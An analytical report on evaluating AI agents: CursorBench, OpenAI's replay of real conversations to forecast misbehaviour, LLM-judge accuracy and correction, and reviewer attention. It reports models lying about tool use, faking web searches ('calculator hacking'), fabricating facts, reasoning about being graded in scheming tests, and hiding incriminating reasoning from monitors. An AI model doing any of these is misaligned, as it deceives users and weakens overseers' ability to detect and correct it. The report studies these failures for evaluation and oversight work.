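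The resulting tests look quite unlike public ones. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual counterpart. The median request is only 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public suites. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts even though the second and third had succeeded, points to a file and some logs, and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The real cause is in a separate program that converts the code, where a bug carried an error from the first attempt into the later ones. Another task, described in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, consists of an error trace and the word "fix". Such requests have many good solutions, so Cursor uses agents as graders.

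Jain says Cursor renews the suite every few months. According to the changelog on Cursor's public leaderboard, version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and fixing code. Later versions added planning, code review and instruction following, and version 4.0 added much longer tasks. The current version, 4.1, changed some tasks and gave agents more time.

Renewing a test suite keeps it close to current work, but, like repairing one, it means old and new scores can't be compared. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%, apparently on an earlier version of the suite, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on version 4.1, though the model almost certainly didn't get worse.

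Cursor claims that CursorBench's model rankings match those from the company's live measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. The live measures combine signals from developers' interactions with signals of output quality. If the claim is true, a test that takes hours could partly replace an experiment on users. But the evidence is thin, because Cursor built the suite and chose the live measures, and Jain presents the comparison as a chart without defining the measures or giving margins of error.

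The claim is still easy to believe because CursorBench runs models inside Cursor's own software, on the kind of work people do there. The choice of software alone can change a model's score by more than ten points. A bank that sampled its own cases and ran them in its own system would probably also predict its live results better than it would with a public suite.

Cursor sells some of the models it ranks. Its Composer 2 came second of ten on CursorBench but fifth on the multilingual SWE-bench when Cursor ran both. The gap could come from bias, or from Cursor having trained the model for the work that CursorBench samples. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so Cursor's owner now also has an interest in the rankings. The current leaderboard shows no obvious favouritism. Grok 4.7, which Cursor helped train, ranks no higher than 22nd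 of 53, counting each model once per effort setting.

A private suite can also leak. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* claimed in March 2026 that using internal sessions completely avoids contamination. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data and given the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of the announcement.

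The method also misses requests that engineers drop after giving up on the agent. These requests leave no committed code to trace, so some of the hardest ones may never enter the suite. The bank could avoid this by drawing closed cases at random, including conversations that customers abandoned, and having an employee write down what should have happened.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

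OpenAI's deployment simulation method uses far more records and needs no reference solutions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

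To simulate a release, the researchers pick a user message at random from recent conversations and delete everything after it. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined. An LLM judge also checks each reply for 20 known kinds, such as inventing tool results, claiming to have finished work when it hasn't, or producing hateful content. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the actual rates with the forecast.

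Unlike a regression test, a replay can reveal a failure that the old model never had. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations and found that the audit would have detected the behaviour beforehand. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

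### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use difficult prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the difficult prompts predicted whether each kind of content would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

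The gap is real but less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concern extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely changed, it is 20 against 16. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

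The researchers also tried to forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, meaning that if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7. The 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 listed in the full paper have about the same median. But assuming that every rate would stay the same as it was with GPT-5.2 also gives a median error factor of about 1.5. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption overall, but it did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average.

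The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
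| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a team that assumed no change would have missed. But its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. Anyone who relied on that forecast would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

The simulation came closer than the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most. But choosing those behaviours after the release guarantees that the assumption of no change is off by a factor of at least 1.5. Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change, so a team would have to act on all 20 forecasts.

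To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations it had already had with users. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come mainly from how the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT software. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, so later forecasts may well be better.

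The GPT-5.4 forecasts were preregistered, as OpenAI says, but only the first set preceded the model's release. The researchers registered that set just before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, the day before they looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced it. The first set did not significantly outperform either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change.

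OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It had roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the older models, and a behaviour occurring at exactly that rate would be absent from a sample of that size 37% of the time. Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, so even with 700,000 conversations they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000.

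The bank would have about 10,000 cases after a year. Replaying them all would take about a day of computing and give it a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 3,300. That's useful, but it isn't enough to rule out the severe failures that concern the bank most.

### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can inflate its test scores. Replayed conversations should be harder for the model to recognize as tests because real people wrote the messages.

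Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics competition, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

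A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones. The rate was 1.5% in the mathematics competition and 29% in SWE-bench. It was 62% in tests designed to elicit scheming and 76% in tests designed to elicit cheating. Metagaming therefore seems to be most common in tests of whether a model will misbehave, where it also distorts the results most.

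These results are strong for ordinary chat, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation that contains another model's replies, and it might detect the change of style. Replay also helps least with rare and severe situations. The bank's records will contain few attempts to take over someone else's account, so the bank will still need to invent fraud attempts, which an agent may recognise as tests.

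### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Replaying a recorded chat requires one new reply, but replaying an agent's work may require hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and systems that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used its programming agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. They continued the sessions with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 made up the tool responses. They gave it several aids:

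- The original session, so that a repeated call can get the same result, including any failure that happened the first time.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can actually run commands.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, a third model compared the real continuation of a session with a simulated one and chose which it thought was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

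That shows that one judge found the responses plausible, but they could still be wrong. If a simulated card system accepted every request that looked reasonable, it would hide format errors that a test on the live system can catch. Comparing misbehaviour rates between simulated and real sessions is more informative. OpenAI reports that when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to simulate its own Codex sessions, the rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. The bank could avoid much of the problem by restoring a copy of its database and running its own tools on it. It would then need to simulate only outside systems.

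OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In the June study, the judge read the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. If the judge did the same here, the number of flags could have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

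### Privacy and public records

Companies hold the best records but usually can't share their users' conversations, so outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts with the same data. They can instead use *WildChat*, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to share their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these public conversations with three newer models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent records. The replays also correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and they produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had seen little reason to expect the conversations, which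 date from 2023 and 2024, to work at all.

It worked worst for behaviours related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times larger than for the others. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 across eight misalignment behaviours, since those eight include all six. Larger errors for agent behaviours are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages. A bank would have an even bigger problem with public data, since very few people asked a free chatbot to cancel a bank card.

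Privacy also limits what a company can do with its own records. Because of OpenAI's exclusions, its forecasts describe only the users who share their data, and business customers may see different failures. At the bank, nearly every case contains a name, an address or an account number. Deleting these details would ruin any test of whether the agent verifies a caller's identity, so the bank would have to replace them with invented ones that match across the conversation, the database and the documents, much as Zapier does when it builds synthetic copies.

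### What a new domain lacks

All three methods need records of earlier use. On the day the agent moves from the shop to the bank, it has no bank failures to turn into tests and no bank conversations to replay. The shop's records would show how a new model handles returns and exchanges.

The bank does have last year's cases, which its employees handled. It could cut each one off at a customer's message and have the agent write the next reply. No study described here has tried this, but it seems worth doing, since even the old and unrepresentative WildChat conversations gave OpenAI some useful information. The replies would show how the agent responds to real customers' problems. They would show much less about how its own conversations would develop, because an employee had handled each one up to that point.

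The same problem affects every replay to some extent. Suppose the old agent always verified the caller's identity in its first reply, and the new one sometimes doesn't. In a replay that starts at the customer's fourth message, the old agent has already done this, so the new agent looks safe. The customer's later messages also answer the old agent's questions, as in traffic teeing, and with a different agent the customer might have left sooner. Williams and colleagues found that using conversations from the previous model caused fairly small errors, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products. They warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. Replacing an employee with an agent is a much larger change than replacing one GPT-5 model with the next.

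The bank could start more of its replays at the customer's first message, before anyone has influenced the conversation, and let a simulated customer continue from there. These tests would then depend on how realistic the simulated customer is, which is a weakness of its own.

Records also go out of date. Customers ask about new products, and a policy change may alter the right answer to an older case. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of that. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which would still leave OpenAI with hundreds of thousands. The bank's records from the past month would reliably show only faults more common than about 1 in 290. With the whole year's records, it could find much rarer faults, but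 someone would have to check which old cases still have the same right answer.

The bank can at least make its first real cases usable later. From the first day, it should store each conversation along with the tool results, the relevant account data and the version of the policy that applied. If it keeps only the messages, an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure three months later will have to guess what the agent saw.

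## How much human work does each method need?

Most of the work on a test suite comes before it produces any results. Someone has to write each task, work out the correct outcome, build the grader and read transcripts to check its verdicts. When the bank changes a policy, someone has to update the affected tests. Live feedback takes little work to start, but the work continues for as long as the agent runs. People have to read cases, decide which ones went wrong, find the cause, supply the right action and approve the change.

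Few figures have been published on how much human work each method needs. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar write that evaluation and the study of errors have taken 60% to 80% of development time on their projects. Most of that time went into reading transcripts and understanding failures rather than building automatic checks. Their figure may be high for an ordinary team, since they specialise in evaluation. They suggest that even a team that already has tests should read at least 100 new transcripts every two to four weeks, plus 10 to 20 a week in between.

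### The bank's hours

How much work the bank's employees do depends mostly on how many real cases they read. Suppose each of the bank's 50 tests takes 3 hours to write and check, upkeep takes 10 hours a month, and reviewing each of its roughly 870 real cases a month takes 6 minutes. The bank and all these figures are hypothetical.

| Work | Hours at the start | Hours per month | Total after 2 months | Total after 12 months | Total after 24 months |
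|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 150 | 10 | 170 | 270 | 390 |
| Review of every case | 0 | 87 | 174 | 1,044 | 2,088 |
| Review of one case in five | 0 | 17.4 | 35 | 209 | 418 |

After two months, reviewing every case has taken more human work in total than the test suite. Reviewing one case in five takes about 20 months to reach that point, and the bank may have replaced the agent by then.

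The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If each test took 10 hours to write, full review would take six and a half months to use more hours than the suite, and reviewing one case in five would take more than five years. Ten hours is reasonable, since the maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent over 40 on each task. However, the six minutes allowed per review cover only the verdict. If 20% of the reviewed cases are failures and each takes another half hour to diagnose, the time needed to review one case in five doubles to about 35 hours a month. Failed tests need diagnosis too, although an engineer can rerun a test but not an interaction with a real customer.

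The comparison also treats tests and reviews as substitutes, although they find different faults. The bank may have to review cases anyway, because of regulation or because it has decided to check every case in a canary release. It would then only have to decide whether the suite is worth another 150 hours. The suite would also take fewer hours than that, because each reviewed case supplies a real request and an employee's view of the right answer.

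A company with a million cases a week would need 100,000 hours of reading each week to cover them all. But it could estimate its overall failure rate about as precisely as the bank does by reading forty random cases a week, which would take the same four hours. The precision of a random sample depends on the number of cases in it, and hardly at all on the share of traffic they represent.

### What an LLM judge saves

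An LLM judge can read every case and pass only some of them to people. Suppose the bank's agent handles 160 of its 200 weekly cases well and 40 badly, and the judge is right about 90% of each group. It will flag 36 of the failures and 16 of the good cases. Employees can read the 52 flagged cases in about five hours instead of spending 20 hours on all 200, but they will miss the four failures the judge didn't flag.

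Whether 90% agreement with human labels is realistic depends on what the judge has to decide. In *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, three judges matched human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 transcripts. *iPrefBench* (2026), a suite for phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria across 100 transcripts, though only one person labelled each transcript.

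Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Kappa is a stricter measure because it allows for chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*AgentLTL* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compared an LLM judge with a rule-based check of whether an agent's answer was supported by what its tools had returned. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 transcripts, which sounds respectable. But the rule-based check passed only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%, so two graders handing out verdicts at random at those rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. Kappa was 0.09. (Neither grader was a person, so this shows a problem with the statistic and says little about the judge's accuracy.)

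By this stricter measure, the judges in *EVIDENT* still did well, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87, and the judge in *iPrefBench* reached 0.89. The hypothetical judge in the bank example would have a kappa of about 0.72.

Judges agree with people less when the question is about how the agent worked. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents tried to explain the inner workings of small parts of a neural network. Judges agreed with people about the final explanations, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.86 on two measures, but reached only 0.48 on whether the agent's plan for validating its explanation was sound. The human labellers also agreed with each other less on that question. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for four kinds of fault in transcripts of agents working together. The judge's kappa against the majority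 of the experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The experts' agreement with each other was only moderate to substantial, which limits how closely a judge can match them.

So the bank might trust a judge on whether the agent answered the customer's question, but be more careful about using one to decide whether the agent investigated a disputed transaction properly. It doesn't need a judge to tell whether the agent cancelled the card, because code can check the database.

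None of these results come from banking, and the bank would have to test its own judge. *AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, with 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each. Developers put a few examples in the judge's instructions, use others to refine them, and keep the rest for one final test. The refining set and the final test should each have 30 to 50 good cases and 30 to 50 bad ones, if possible. The guide also warns of weekly upkeep.

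At six minutes a label, 200 labels take 20 hours, so labelling for five judges would take 100 hours, two-thirds of the time needed to build the test suite. Finding the bad examples can take much longer than labelling them. If a kind of failure affects 2% of cases, finding 60 examples by random search would mean reading about 3,000 cases, or 15 weeks of the bank's traffic. In practice the team would look where the failure is likely, such as in complaints or unusually long conversations, or provoke it in tests.

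### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a good estimate of the overall success rate. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another suite for phone agents, a judge disagreed with people on 148 criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

In the invented bank example, the judge passes 144 good cases and 4 bad ones, so the agent's success rate appears to be 74% when it is really 80%. The judge underestimates the rate because good cases outnumber bad ones, which gives it more chances to fail a good case than to pass a bad one.

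*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity, here the share of good cases it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad cases it fails. (*AI Evals* uses the opposite convention, in which a "positive" is an error.) The observed pass rate is made up of good cases passed correctly and bad cases passed by mistake:

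observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 0.74 and both accuracies at 0.9, the true rate is 0.64/0.80, or 0.80.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of the judge's two accuracies, which come from human labels. If the bank estimates specificity from 20 bad cases, of which the judge correctly failed 18, the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. The agent's true success rate would be 73% at the low end of that interval and 82% at the high end. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often recommendation systems suggested items that weren't in the catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates came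 out below zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the correction's denominator is 0.2, so every point of error in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

Another method corrects the judge's overall pass rate without using the two accuracies. The judge grades every case, and an employee grades a small random sample of them. The bank subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample from the employee's, then adds the difference to the judge's overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 74% of a month's cases. In a random sample of 100, the employee passes 82 and the judge passes 76. The difference is 6 points, so the estimate is 80%.

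If the judge and the employee disagree on 10 of the 100 cases, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 7.5 for the employee's 100 labels alone. To get that precision without the judge, the employee would have to label about 150 cases. Using the judge therefore saves about five hours, but the employee still has to label 100 cases. A more accurate judge would save more. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight on the judge's verdicts to make the estimate as precise as possible.

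The methods also differ in how long their human labels stay useful. *Bias and Uncertainty* notes that a team can reuse a judge's sensitivity and specificity for a new model, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's work. The average difference applies to only one model, so each new version needs a new human sample. Reuse would save labeling for a bank that updates its agent every month, but it is risky because a new version may fail in a new way that the judge is bad at detecting.

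Both methods rely on the human labels being independent of the judge. In the study of recommendation systems, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. According to the paper itself, this pulls people towards that verdict. The design in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is better because three experts labelled 100 transcripts with the same information as the judge but without seeing its verdicts.

### Which cases should people read?

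Employees' time is best spent on cases where the judge is likely to be wrong, and running the judge several times is one way to find them. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) breaks each task into subgoals, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N", and has a judge decide several times whether the agent met each one. In one airline task that an agent attempted 20 times, the verdicts varied a lot for only two attempts. In one of those, the agent invented a price of $2,613, which was higher than the real price, and then never made the booking.

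But a judge that misinterprets the policy can give the same wrong verdict every time, so the bank also needs to read some cases where the judge gave consistent verdicts. *AI Evals* likewise recommends including some random cases in every batch, because classifiers tend to select the kinds of problems they can already detect.

The bank could spend its four hours a week on 20 doubtful cases and 20 chosen at random from the other 180. It would then have to weight the results, because each random case represents nine. If 10 of the doubtful cases and 3 of the random ones are failures, the estimate is 10 + 27 = 37 failures in 200 cases, or 18.5%. Pooling the 40 cases without weighting them would give 32.5%, because half of them were chosen for being doubtful.

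### Making each correction go further

A correction is more useful for the work it takes if the agent also applies it to later cases. In the experiment on abstracts and charts, twenty sessions with one person were enough to improve an agent's first drafts. However, agents often fail to follow recorded corrections.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents act against a user's earlier corrections. They found 142 such cases in 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. They turned some of these into 19 tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up files and followed the person's preferred workflow, and ran six models on them. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks with no record of the corrections, 42.5% with Mem0 (a system that stores and retrieves memories), and 55.0% with all the person's rules in their instructions.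 Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. The best result, 70.1%, came from giving each rule explicit criteria and checking the agent's work against them.

TellOnce automatically turns users' corrections into rules and checks. When a user corrects the agent, a language model determines whether the correction should last, where it applies and what the exceptions are. It then writes a rule and, where possible, a check that uses code or an LLM judge. Before the check goes into use, the system generates examples of compliance and violation, and a separate model call labels them without being given the expected labels. If its labels differ from the expected ones, the system revises the check or leaves the rule as advice. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back to the agent.

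The main tests used simulated users. Three of these users corrected the agents during a learning phase. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often agents broke a user's preferences on ClawArena, one of the two suites.

| Model | No memory | PGMem, the best competing system | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
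| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |

On travel-planning tasks from the other suite, MemoryArena, TellOnce reduced violations to 12.6–14.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was only 3 points better than PGMem. Task scores hardly changed in either suite, so the agents did things the user's way more often but performed the tasks about as well as before.

The researchers also tested TellOnce with feedback meant to improve the work, again from simulated users. They used *SWE-Together* (2026), a programming suite that checks whether an agent's final code is right and separately counts the corrections it needed. After TellOnce had learned from 60 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at 49 new tasks scored 38.6, compared with 37.0 without TellOnce. By the end of each conversation, the gap had widened to 68.2 versus 62.8. GPT-5.6 Luna's final score was only 0.6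 points higher with TellOnce.

TellOnce suits a programmer who has the right to decide how the agent should work. The bank's customers don't have that right, so their complaints shouldn't automatically become rules.

In *Agent Gym*, Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) put an expert in charge of each rule for correcting an agent's output. Their system, from Google Cloud, applies the rules afterwards, without changing the agent. An expert reviews a case and explains in ordinary language what was wrong. A language model turns the explanation into a rule, with conditions for when it applies and an action to take. Depending on the error, the correction may be a fixed value or new text from a language model. Code then checks that the rule has a valid format, matches the case under review and doesn't match cases it shouldn't. If it matches too many, the model narrows the conditions, for example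 to one supplier or a range of amounts, and tries again up to three times. The rule takes effect only if the expert approves it.

The method is attractive because an expert can correct the agent without waiting for an engineer. Omran and colleagues built a working version for processing invoices, but they report no measurements of accuracy, of experts' time or of how many errors the rules prevent. They did not test it with real or simulated users. Their claim that the automatic checks guarantee a rule's correctness is too strong, because the checks compare the rule with a sample of existing cases, and a new domain has few of them. At the bank, a rule about lost cards could pass because no exception has come up yet.

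### How often do people step in?

Feedback from real use depends on people noticing mistakes. Data on how often they intervene come mostly from programming, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, programmers pushed back after almost half their prompts. The most common kind of user kept a steady goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output.

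Users rarely interrupt an agent while it works. In Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code users, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to Blockchain News. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share was above 40%, as The Decoder also reports. Experienced users seem to have switched from approving individual steps to watching for trouble, which may be a sensible use of their attention. The figures don't show how many of the agent's mistakes they caught.

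Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about each of many small ones.

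### Do reviewers keep paying attention?

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

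Anthropic had a product to justify, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. People might be more careful with their own files, but evidently not careful enough: *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

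The bank's employees would be reviewing finished cases, which is closer to reviewing code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. From the first tenth to the last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period.

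Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument isn't convincing on its own, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality.

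In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake the researchers knew about but the visible checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would do little to reveal missed mistakes.

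Results varied more with skill and time. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing it, so the experiment doesn't show that longer reviews find more mistakes. But these times make the bank's six minutes a case look optimistic. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing one in five cases would take 31 hours a month, and the total hours would overtake those for the test suite in seven months instead of 20.

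Better software for reviewers may not make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people agree with a system more often if they see its decision before making their own. This is a problem for shadow mode, where the employee starts from the agent's proposal. In a sample of cases, the employee could instead decide before seeing the proposal.

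*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting how many cases each person reviews, leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules, and reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. It also suggests slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Besides keeping people alert, these planted errors can measure the reviewers' specificity, so the correction for an LLM judge works equally well for a person. Suppose the bank's reviewers pass 94% of real cases but catch only 60% of the planted errors. If they never fail a good case, the agent's true success rate is (0.94 + 0.6 − 1)/(1 + 0.6 − 1), or 90%, so it fails 10% of the time rather than the 6% found in review. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, so the bank should copy them from failures its reviewers missed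 as well as from those they caught.
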